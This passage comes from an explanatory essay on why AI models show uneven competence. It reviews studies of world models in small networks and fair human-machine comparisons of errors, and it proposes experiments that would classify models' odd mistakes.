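Other studies have found the opposite combination, in which the output looks sensible but the process behind it does not. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The pickup and drop-off points came from real taxi rides, and the researchers filled in the routes between them using shortest paths, shortest paths with noise, or random walks. The largest networks had 1.5 billion parameters.

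The networks were good at planning routes, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied, it looked little like the real one. As a result, the networks' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. A driver who has only learned which turn usually comes next may similarly be lost after one wrong turn, because they have no accurate map in mind from which to plan a new route.

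Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test with planets. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different simulated solar system. The network predicted the next position almost perfectly in solar systems it had not seen.

Johannes Kepler could also predict planets' positions accurately, because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to problems other than orbits. Under this law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using 1% of the correct forces as examples.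 If it already used the force to predict positions, it should have needed few examples, but its answers for the other 99% were poor.

The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Applied to the network's force predictions for five sets of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One depended only on a planet's mass, not on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

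These results show that the network's answers about force did not follow any single sensible law. The five formulas do not show that the network contained five strange laws of gravity, because a program that has to fit a formula to bad predictions will still return one.

Vafa and colleagues found a possible reason in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, then trained them further to draw the board. The drawings often had pieces in the wrong places, but these wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training had rewarded the networks only for predicting moves, and because different boards can allow the same moves, they could do that without learning where every piece was.

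### What it took to find gravity

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of the data caused much of the failure with planets. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and made each bin a token. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, so it had to learn the order of the bins from the orbits.

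Liu and colleagues used a probe to check how accurately the original network represented positions. The positions the probe recovered scored 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network cannot easily compute a force that depends on distance if it represents positions only roughly.

They trained new networks on simpler data, with one planet at a time and the same sun throughout, and gave the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the networks to cope with such errors. The kind of method they learned then depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

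| Positions the network could see | Match with the shape of the ellipse | Match with the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 of a planet's positions, a network can work out the whole ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would. With only two, it can't do that accurately, but it can use Newton's method. If the time between observations is short, the next position is roughly twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus a correction for the force. A planet that moves from 1.0 to 1.1 would reach 1.2 next if nothing pulled on it, and the correction accounts for the pull of gravity.

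So a network of this general type can learn to compute forces, and the original failure was not a fixed limit. But the networks had to be retrained with different data and a much shorter context window, which means the original network lacked something that prompting could not have supplied.

The reply also does not answer part of the original challenge. Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network could apply the force to a new task, whereas Liu and colleagues used probes to show that the force was present in the network's state. Because every planet had the same sun, the new networks did not have to learn how gravity depends on the sun's mass.

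The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that computed forces, because it used many positions, which reduces the effect of noise. Someone comparing only their predictions would therefore have preferred the network that didn't use Newton's law.

### A task with two layers

The taxi and planet studies compare a network with a map or a law that it was not trained to learn. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) examines the intermediate steps, using a task small enough to check every possible board.

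On each turn, a network sees a board of four weights, each placed in one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1, measured in twelfths. A total of 12 or less makes the board low, 24 or more makes it high, and anything in between is neutral. A hidden switch turns on after a high board, turns off after a low one, and stays as it was after a neutral one. The network has to predict whether the next board will be low, neutral or high. The probabilities of these outcomes, in that order, are 50%, 25% and 25% when the switch is off, and 25%, 25% and 50% when it is on.

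Suppose the switch is on and the total in slot 1 is 13. The board is neutral, the switch stays on, and a high board is most likely to come next. If the total had been 12, the board would have been low, the switch would have turned off, and the forecast would have reversed. So a very small addition error can make the prediction completely wrong.

Tsiokos trained small networks only to make the predictions, then used probes to test what they had learned about the totals. The networks had learned the totals only as far as the predictions required them. After training, the probes read the total in slot 1 correctly on 97% to 98% of boards, compared with 26% to 37% before. For the four slots that did not affect the predictions, the figure fell from about 30% to between 5% and 10%. In another version of the task, where any slot could matter, the probes read all five totals on 88% to 95% of boards.

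The networks' predictions were excellent on average, with an error less than a thirtieth of the pass mark. But on some specially constructed sequences of boards, they predicted as if the switch were in the wrong position. Those predictions were off by about 25 percentage points, the full difference between the correct forecasts for the two switch positions.

Such failures don't show up in average scores because the sequences are rare. Some contained eight neutral boards in a row, which would happen by chance once in 65,536 tries. In ordinary play, a low or high board soon resets the switch.

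In a later round of the study, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 boards and found that three networks had misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of them. Of these 473 mistakes, 433 were on boards whose total was within one twelfth of a cutoff, although such boards make up less than 4% of all boards. This is what one would expect if the networks added approximately, because an approximate total is good enough for almost all boards, but not when 12 and 13 lead to different answers.

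These misread boards explain only part of the failures. The network made predictions outside the permitted range on 42 of the 162 sequences that Tsiokos selected for closer study. It had misread the current board in 20 of those 42 and failed to carry the switch forward correctly in three. The other 19 remain unexplained.

Another experiment tested whether networks that could work out the totals also used them. Tsiokos trained some networks to report the totals and make predictions, then fed the reported totals into the prediction step. He gave other networks the correct totals. The table gives the number of misread boards in three training runs of each kind.

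| How the prediction step received the totals | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network reported them, but they did not go to the prediction step | 331 | 725 | 637 |
| The network's reports went to the prediction step | 117 | 43 | 39 |
| Correct totals, given as numbers on a scale | 317 | 121 | 10 |
| Correct totals, with a separate input for each value | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Connecting the reports to the prediction step removed between 65% and 94% of the mistakes. The networks must therefore have had useful information that they did not fully use in their predictions, as janus suspected of GPT-3. But the form of the information mattered just as much. Tsiokos suggests, but did not test, that this is because a network given numbers on a scale has to learn exactly where to draw the line between 12 and 13, whereas separate inputs keep the two values apart from the start.

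Further training could also damage an ability. Tsiokos took a network that added correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained it for a single step on predictions alone. In three runs, it then got only 393, 5 and 518 cases right. If something similar happens in large models, training that improves one skill could damage, unnoticed, another that depends on the same parts.

Whether this finding extends to larger systems is an open question. The networks had about 40,000 parameters, each condition had only three runs, and Tsiokos says the test on larger systems is still to be done. The study does make it harder to say simply that a model has or lacks an ability, because a network can contain a nearly correct total but fail to pass it on, or receive a perfect total and still make a bad prediction.

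### A puzzle that is already solved

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses the 15 puzzle to show an odd failure whose cause is easy to follow. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order.

Bhatia turned the puzzle into a language with 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty space, and a full stop. The first 16 tokens of a sentence give the starting board. Each token after that is the tile to move, and the full stop marks the end of the solution. He generated a million random boards, solved them with a program, and trained a small GPT network to predict the next token of the solutions.

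The network solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, nearly always with exactly the same moves as the program. It can't have memorised the answers, because it had seen solutions for only a million of the more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave it a board that needed only one more move. The network made a few unnecessary moves and tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on an already solved board, where it only had to write a full stop. The software always picked the most likely token, and the network had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so unlucky sampling did not cause these failures.

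The network failed on the puzzles people find easiest because they were the least familiar from its training. It trained on random boards, which are almost always thoroughly mixed up. Only about one in three million random boards can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million of them will probably not include even one.

However, every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from solved, so the network had met that position a million times and learned to finish from it. It had always reached the position after a long series of moves and had never seen it written out as a starting board. A person would choose a move by looking at the current board, regardless of how it was reached, whereas the network's ability to finish depended on having reached the board through earlier moves.

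This shows that the network had not learned a general rule for choosing a move from any board, but it doesn't show exactly what the network had learned. Probing the network's state for the positions of the tiles could help. If the state contained the correct positions when the network produced the impossible move, the error was in how it chose the move, whereas if the positions were wrong, the network had failed to keep track of the board.

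Another useful test would be to train a new network on easy boards as well as hard ones. If it succeeded, that would show that the network could learn the rule and that the original training data had not required it, much as the star-shaped maze became learnable when the answers ran backwards. Commercial language models learn from far more varied data than this network did, so they should have fewer gaps as simple as this one, though nobody can list all the situations that their training data leaves out.

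### Is it an algorithm or a set of shortcuts?

Millière and Rathkopf are right that a method can be unlike ours and still count as competence. But then we need some way to tell an unfamiliar algorithm from a set of shortcuts. Checking for memorised material is not enough, since Claude's addition and a child's both rely on a memorised table. It is more useful to ask how the method performs:

- Range: does it work for all the inputs that the task covers, including those that were rare or absent in training?
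- Reliability: how often does it fail within that range, and do the failures have a pattern?
- Response to changed conditions: does the answer change when something relevant changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does?

The best test of nost's idea of compressed memorisation is the range of inputs the model can handle, but testing it on new inputs is not enough. Bhatia's 3,000 random boards were all new to the network, but they were scrambled the same way as the training boards, and only boards chosen by a different rule exposed the problem.

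Where a method fails is as informative about its reliability as how often it fails. Tsiokos's networks made most of their mistakes next to a cutoff, which suggests that they used a general but slightly inaccurate method, which more precise addition might fix. The sliding-tile network failed on the whole group of nearly solved boards, which suggests that its method did not cover them.

Response to changed conditions is the hardest to judge fairly, because any method will fail if the conditions change enough. School addition, for example, breaks down for very long numbers if there is no paper. A failure counts against a method only if handling the changed conditions is part of the task. Solving the 15 puzzle clearly includes recognising a solved board, and planning a taxi route includes coping with a closed street, but predicting where a planet will be next does not include stating the force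 on it. So the failure that Vafa and colleagues found shows that their network had not learned Newton's law, but it does not by itself show that the network predicted orbits by a shortcut.

The ellipse network of Liu and colleagues works reliably for orbits of many shapes around a single sun, where an ellipse is the correct answer. If a second sun came close, the planet would no longer follow an ellipse. A method based on forces would only need to add the second sun's pull, but a method that continues ellipses would no longer work. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in such unfamiliar situations.

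Whether the ellipse method is a shortcut therefore depends on the task. It predicts orbits around one sun well, but it is a poor substitute for a theory of motion. Users of a commercial model decide how broad the task is, and they seldom know what the training covered. Someone who asks for directions expects them to work when a road is closed. By that standard, the taxi networks had learned only shortcuts, even though their ordinary routes were good.

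## Would people fail in the same way under the same conditions?

Calling a failure odd means comparing a model with a person. For example, the networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes compare badly with a driver who knows the streets and can get round a closed one. But researchers often test only the model and assume what a person would do. Even when they test people, the people may get clearer instructions or more practice.

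### Matching the limits

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to work out whether a failure shows missing knowledge or some other limitation. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests they did expect unsupported things to fall.

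The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. His examples are mostly image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changes too small for people to see can make a classifier label a picture of a cat as a dog. Some researchers took this as a sign that machines process images in a completely different way, but human eyes blur fine detail, while the program gets the exact value of every pixel. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues therefore put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers. To fool these classifiers, the changes had to make the cat look more like a dog, and people who briefly saw the altered picture also tended to call it a dog.

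Researchers can also test people under a machine's limits. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the bars and swirls, but the classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people pick from such labels too, the people agreed with the classifier more often than chance.

A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and models. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops suddenly. When image classifiers were tested on the patches that worked best for people, their accuracy fell only gradually, which seemed to show a basic difference in how people and classifiers see. With patches chosen for the classifiers, their accuracy also dropped suddenly.

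A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone's machine example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on this kind of problem, and all of them performed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. People and networks had the same two possible answers, and even ducklings can learn similar tasks, so it is hard to blame the failure on an unfair test. These were image networks of the 2010s, so their failure isn't direct evidence about language models.

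### The idealised human

A comparison can also be unfair because researchers overestimate people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for assuming that only human-like behaviour counts as intelligent while also exaggerating how well people think. In some studies of apes, for instance, children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. Researchers could overlook this difference because they assumed that such comforts would not affect a child's reasoning.

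Buckner applies this to the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and the brain may replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner concludes that tens of thousands of examples might be a fairer count than one. The figure is only a rough estimate, since successive views of one toy vary much less than photographs of thousands of different toys.

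He argues that a machine's failure can't show that it differs from people if people fail in the same way. He doesn't try to prove that networks think like people, and he leaves language out of his argument.

### Practice for people but not for models

Andrew Lampinen applied this kind of matching to language models in 2023. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the dispute that led to Lampinen's study. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had tested whether people and models could make verbs agree with their subjects in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", where "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". GPT-2-XL was almost perfect on shorter nested sentences. When the researchers added a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet", its accuracy fell below chance, which is 50% when a verb can be only singular or plural.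 GPT-3 did no better than chance on the longer sentences. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that models of this type are fundamentally limited in handling long nested structures.

But the people in the experiment had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, several example sentences before each test. The model then did better than the people had, even on the hardest sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, it also handled deeper nesting than the researchers had tried on people.

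Lampinen also looked again at the human results and found that, even after training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. So people fail in much the same way when they have had little practice.

As with GPT-3's translations, the examples probably showed Chinchilla what the task required rather than teaching it grammar. Chinchilla's success refutes the broad claim that models of this type can't handle such sentences, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2-XL and GPT-3, which are different models, would have succeeded with examples.

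### Stew on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested people and models on everyday reasoning, where models are often faulted for being sensitive to small changes. They wrote 433 short problems about objects, actions and directions, each with two possible answers. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In other versions, the reader sees the outcome and chooses the cause.

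The researchers recruited 162 people online in January 2025 and excluded 20 who failed attention checks or answered too quickly. The remaining 142 each did 55 problems and were right only 71% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%.

The table compares them with Gemma-4-12B, the open model that best matched the human results. The model's score is its raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one, so a positive score means the right answer scored higher.

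| Kind of problem | Example | People right | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | Ali pours water into an empty cup | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | Ali tilts one side of a seesaw | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state alone | Ali fills the sink while an empty glass is on the table | 79% | 2.7 |
| Front and back, distant place | Ali faces away from Chicago and turns around | 75% | 4.5 |
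| An action leaves an object where it is | Ali bumps a lamp next to a glass of wine | 70% | −1.0 |
| Front and back, nearby object | A painting is to Ali's left, and Ali turns left | 67% | 1.3 |
| Compass directions, distant place | Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, nearby object | A painting is north of Ali, who turns around | 58% | −7.3 |

If Ali turns around, a city or painting that was to the north is still to the north. Both people and models did better with the city. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where people rarely think in compass directions.

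In another set of problems, the researchers changed only the object. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder. When stew was on the table instead, fewer than 1% said it would get colder. People were also twice as likely to think that a teapot had made the table wet when it fell over as that a jar had, though both were empty. Gemma's answers varied even more with the object than people's did.

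The stew result may be less of a mistake than it looks. Someone who turns on the stove when there is stew on the table probably means to heat the stew, but people seldom reheat coffee on the stove. Readers may have filled in a missing step of the story. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked for the more likely of two answers.

The scoring may also contain mistakes. In one example in the paper, a box is east of Ali, who turns around, and the paper marks "West of" as correct, although the box is still east of Ali. If the same mistake affected the scoring and not just the list of examples, some of the answers counted as errors shared by people and models would be correct.

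### Were people just careless?

People might have done badly because they were bored or guessing. To check, the researchers gave the problems to a second group, whose size the paper gives as 70 in one passage and 49 in another. Later in the session, each person retried the problems they had got wrong and had to explain their second answer.

People tended to repeat their mistakes. Getting a problem wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong the second time by 3.84, and the correlation between people's first and second scores was 0.60. It is unclear how the 3.84 was calculated, because the comparison requires repeating some problems that people had first got right, and the paper describes repeating only the ones they got wrong. Still, carelessness doesn't easily explain why some people defended their wrong answers in writing.

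So people, too, get certain questions wrong every time they are asked, much as leading models failed some prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* every time. A consistent mistake therefore doesn't by itself show that a system lacks something people have.

Lupyan found in 2013 that people who can correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for an odd number, and that many who get it right still call it "less even" than 400. The test for "potemkin understanding" relies on the assumption that a person who can state a rule can also apply it, and these results weaken that assumption.

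### How much of the error is shared?

Two systems can agree fairly often without having anything in common. People were right 71% of the time and Gemma 61%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 43% of the problems and both wrong on 11%, so they would match on 54%. To show that errors are shared, researchers have to show that the same problems are hard for both.

Gemma's scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of problem type and question form. Part of this could be because some types of problem are harder for everyone. Within a single type, the match was only moderate, but it held across the 42 open models and remained after the researchers allowed for how common or surprising the wording was. In 15 of the 22 combinations, Gemma predicted an individual's answers about as well as the average of the other people did.

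Stronger models matched people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above the human average. A model that makes few mistakes can't share many with people, so the match would be lower even if its remaining mistakes were very humanlike. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote longer reasoning on the problems people found harder, which suggests that those problems were harder for it too, although it usually solved them.

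A more serious complication is that the models learned from text that people wrote. If writers usually mention stew and a stove together because someone is about to heat the stew, a model will learn to predict that the stew gets heated. The shared errors could then come from imitating people's writing, even if the process behind them is quite different from human thinking. Controlling for word frequency rules out only the simplest kind of imitation.

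### What produced the human-like answers?

Studdiford and Lupyan also studied the models' attention heads, small parts of each layer that pass information between tokens. For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three that did not, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. They then replaced a head's activity on the original problem with its activity on one of these versions and measured how much the output shifted. Some heads responded more to the relationship between the objects, and others more to which objects they were.

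The heads that responded to particular objects predicted how well people did on each problem better than the heads that responded to abstract relationships. Switching off the object heads also reduced the match between Gemma and people much faster than switching off randomly chosen heads. Switching off the heads for abstract relationships reduced it less than switching off random ones. The pattern was similar when the researchers combined results from 15 models.

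The researchers conclude that the models give human-like answers because they match patterns, and that people probably do much the same in everyday reasoning. If so, "it is only matching patterns" is a poor objection to a model, because it applies to people too. But the models also contained information about the abstract relationships, and people can notice on reflection that the painting is still to the north.

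The evidence about the models is stronger than the evidence about people, because only the models had parts switched off. But some of the models' lost similarity to people may be the result of general damage, since switching off the object-related heads also made their answers less accurate overall. Those heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may disrupt the later layers, and the random heads used for comparison did not have to come from the same layers.

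### Fluent speech with little meaning

Language models can also be compared with people who have language damage from a stroke. In receptive aphasia, people may still speak fluently but have trouble understanding language. In one form, Wernicke's aphasia, what they say often makes little sense. GPT-3's plot summary is somewhat similar, because it reads fluently but has Dumbledore killed and then back in the hospital wing.

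Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, asked whether the resemblance extends beyond outward behaviour. They used brain scans of people at rest, including 52 with receptive aphasia, 182 with other forms of aphasia, 15 who had had a stroke but did not have aphasia, and 63 who had not had a stroke. They divided the brain's activity into nine networks and recorded each as active or inactive at every moment, giving 512 (2^9) possible patterns.

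Some patterns are stable, and activity tends to settle into them. The researchers simulated how long activity would stay in each stable pattern and how often it would move from one to another. They summarised each set of results with a Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if all the values are equal and close to 1 if a few account for almost all of the total.

In people with receptive aphasia, a few of the moves between valleys were much more common than the rest. The more unequal the frequencies of the moves, the worse comprehension tended to be (correlation −0.53).

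The researchers then divided the internal activity of four models into nine groups and analysed it in the same way. The models were ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3. The results for all four were more unequal than those for people without aphasia and close to those for people with Wernicke's aphasia.

Only six people in the study had Wernicke's aphasia, however. The researchers found no significant difference between them and GPT-2 in how unequally activity was spread over the valleys, but a test on six people can easily miss a real difference. The models were also small or old, and ALBERT doesn't write text the way chatbots do. To get a long enough record, the researchers passed ALBERT's activity through the same layer 200,000 times, which never happens in ordinary use.

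Even a close match in Gini coefficients would not show that a model has the same fault as a patient. Two countries can have equally unequal incomes for different reasons. The measure was related to poor comprehension in the patients, but the study did not test whether models with more unequal activity make more mistakes.

Doctors can tell that a patient with aphasia has lost something because the person used to speak normally and a scan shows the damage. A language model has no earlier healthy state to compare it with. If its activity resembles a patient's, that might suggest where to look for a missing part, but it doesn't show that one is missing. Watanabe and colleagues think the causes may differ, since a model's falsehoods may come from inaccurate information it learned, while a stroke damages the links between words and meanings. They add that speech in Wernicke's aphasia tends to be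 less coherent than a model's writing, and that GPT-4 can make people's essays more coherent.

### When the errors match and when they don't

If people make the same mistake under the same conditions, the mistake is no reason to think the model lacks something people have. This holds even if the model learned the mistake from human writing. Mitchell's argument from jagged intelligence is somewhat weaker here, because she contrasts models with people, whose skill at one task usually carries over to similar ones. In Studdiford and Lupyan's problems, swapping coffee for stew was enough to stop people's skill from carrying over.

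But shared errors can't show that the model has everything people have. A person and a model may both fail the stew problem at first, but the person may correct the answer after hearing that the stew never left the table, and apply the lesson to the next problem. The study did not test whether models would do the same. Shared errors on everyday problems also don't show that miscounting letters in "DEEPSEEK" is a human kind of mistake.

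When a mistake persists after researchers have matched the conditions, a real difference becomes more likely, but it could have several causes. Kim and colleagues thought their image networks failed to compare shapes because they had no way of grouping parts of a picture into separate objects, which would be a missing structure. Another persistent difference was related to training. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, most image networks answered "elephant", while people answered "cat". Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate what the object was, and those networks used shape and answered "cat". The original networks had processed the picture differently from people, but networks of the same kind could learn to use shape when their training required it.

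Researchers also have to decide which conditions to match. In the dispute over analogies with a scrambled alphabet, people could look back at the letters as they worked. Taking the alphabet away would make the test harder for them in a similar way, but it would also turn a test of analogy into a test of memory. If people then failed as often as the models, that would show that the puzzle depends on keeping track of the letters, but not whether the models could reason by analogy.

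## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

In the dispute over scrambled alphabets, researchers changed one condition, the scores fell, and both sides explained the result afterwards. Much of the debate follows this pattern. Most studies also record only whether an answer was right, so a slip in long division counts the same as a dead headmaster's return to the hospital wing, although the two explanations disagree mainly about mistakes of the second kind.

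A better experiment would classify mistakes as well as count them, and would vary several conditions on the same tasks. Sinha and colleagues came closest to this when they edited models' earlier answers to separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of length. They did not ask whether a person would have made the same mistakes.

### Rating the kind of mistake

Raters would read each mistake together with the rest of the response and judge whether a person who is otherwise this able could have made it, answering "yes", "no" or "unclear". They would not know whether a person or a model wrote the response, or which condition produced it.

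At least two raters would judge every mistake, and the researchers would report how well they agreed. A simple percentage overstates agreement, because two people who guess will often match. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

People and models can agree that an answer is wrong but disagree about what went wrong. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of 11 languages judge models' answers to maths problems. Claude and the speakers nearly always agreed on whether an answer was right (κ = 0.93). They also judged whether the model that gave the answer had noticed an important detail and then dropped or misused it. They agreed about this on 50.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 45.7%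 expected by chance (κ = 0.09).

The category itself was usable, since a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at κ = 0.66 when unclear cases were left out. Claude agreed with the second group at κ = 0.64 once it had the same instructions as the people. So a model could help rate odd failures, but only after researchers have checked it against people who agree with each other.

Half of the failures in Beesetty's study fit more than one category, but the program recorded only the first match. Reordering the checks raised one category's share from 26% to 76%. Asking a single question avoids this problem. Having few possible answers probably helps too, since human annotators in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) agreed only moderately (κ = 0.41) when they chose among 13 types of error.

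A faulty question can also make sound reasoning look wrong. In one of Beesetty's problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the fact that one group of puppies had spots. The answer key gave 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, so sound reasoning was marked wrong. To find suspicious questions, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, put each question to six models of increasing ability, 20 times per model. They flag a question if stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. This method flagged about half of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Someone still has to read each flagged question to see whether it is faulty, because strong models may share a real weakness.

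Raters may also expect too much of people. Few would guess that many people think a painting to their north has moved when they turn around. The raters should therefore see real human mistakes on the same tasks, mixed in with the models'. Suppose they judge that no person would have made 30% of the human mistakes or 50% of the models' mistakes. If they catch every truly odd mistake, and misjudge 30% of the models' ordinary mistakes as they did people's, then the odd share x of the models' mistakes satisfies x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.5, which makes x about 29%.

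### One set of failures, several changes

The experiment would use one model and perhaps 200 tasks on which it has made an odd mistake, such as continuing a story after a death or counting a long list. The model would first repeat every task with nothing changed. If it fails each task at random 10% of the time, it will fail only about 10% of these tasks on the next attempt. Without this baseline, a change that did nothing would seem to fix 90% of the failures.

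The researchers would then vary four things:

- Sampling: the software draws tokens at random, always takes the likeliest token, or takes the majority answer from 20 random attempts.
- Context: the model receives the full text, only the relevant facts, or the full text with its own earlier mistakes corrected.
- Wording: the prompt keeps its original form or takes another form that would make no difference to a person.
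- Training: the researchers use the original network or a copy that has had brief training on solved examples.

This gives 36 combinations. The majority answers come from the random attempts, so each of the 12 combinations of context, wording and training needs only 20 random attempts and one that always picks the likeliest token. That makes 252 answers per task and 50,400 in all, which is feasible, since *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) used 27,568 continuations from four models. The raters would need to see only a sample of the wrong answers.

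No two stories will match word for word, so a majority vote on a story would have to be about facts, such as whether Dumbledore is alive at the end. The researchers should also keep all 20 answers, as Hu and colleagues do. Suppose a model gets 8 out of 20 right on each of two tasks. The vote will be wrong on the first task if the 12 wrong answers are identical, but right on the second if they are split evenly among six alternatives. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of real policies. A vote over ten attempts raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models kept giving the same wrong answers.

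The condition with corrected mistakes needs the most preparation. Researchers would find the first mistake, cut the text just after it, and have the model continue many times from both the original and the corrected text. They would also need a version with a harmless edit of similar size, to check whether editing itself has an effect. Sinha and colleagues had a related problem when they changed a model's earlier answers but not the steps written beside them, so the two no longer matched. When they used a program to generate steps that matched the answers, earlier mistakes still made later ones more likely.

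If the model can act on files or websites, researchers have to correct the effects of its mistake as well as the text. Suppose it deletes the wrong file and researchers change the record to say that it deleted the right one. The record is now false, and the file stays missing unless they restore it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) warns against correcting only the record.

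### Why the probabilities are needed too

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token, which removes randomness. It can still build on an early mistake, and if that mistake begins with the most likely token, the model will make it every time. A failure that persists at temperature zero may therefore come from a missing algorithm or from a single bad step near the start.

Researchers can help tell these cases apart by reading the probabilities just before the mistake. If Dumbledore's return had a probability of 5%, an unlucky draw is a good explanation, but if it had a probability of 60%, the network was more likely than not to make the mistake. To estimate this probability, researchers could sample 1,000 short continuations from that point and count how many have him alive. The probability of the token "Dumbledore" alone would miss continuations that bring him back as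 "the headmaster" or "a familiar voice".

Researchers would then measure the chance of a further mistake twice, once with the first mistake in place and once with it corrected. If the chance was 70% with the mistake and 5% without it, commitment to the first mistake would explain most of the later ones. Measuring the model's confidence only after the first mistake would be misleading, because high confidence at that point may be a result of the mistake rather than its cause. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models became more confident after they saw answers in their context, even wrong ones.

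Some mistakes begin before the model writes anything. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained small networks on artificial maths problems and used probes to read which quantities each network treated as necessary. Many of the unnecessary steps in the solutions were already visible in the network's state before it wrote the first step, so random sampling during writing can't explain them.

### What each explanation predicts

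The table shows how each change should affect the number of odd failures, compared with repeating the task unchanged. Each row gives the effects expected if one explanation accounted for all the failures.

| Explanation | Likeliest token | Majority of 20 | Relevant facts only | Own mistakes corrected | New wording | Brief training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draws | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Same | Same | Fewer |
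| Commitment to early mistakes | Depends | Depends | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Depends |
| Too much context | Same | Same | Fewer | Same | Same | Same |
| Misleading wording | Same | Same | Same | Same | Fewer | Fewer |
| Missing algorithm | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Fewer, but only on similar tasks |

If the failures come from early mistakes, always choosing the most likely token helps only when the first mistake came from an unlucky random draw. Taking a majority vote across several attempts helps if the attempts go wrong in different ways, and training helps if it prevents the first mistake.

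Correcting the mistakes in the full text can show whether a failure comes from too much context or from early mistakes. Giving the model only the relevant facts removes the mistakes along with the surrounding text, so it can't separate these two explanations. Brief training is the least informative change, because it could help under four of the five explanations.

The row for a missing algorithm is almost all "Same", and an untested constraint would produce an identical row. Evidence for a missing algorithm would be stronger if someone added the supposedly missing part and the failures stopped.

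### When two constraints overlap

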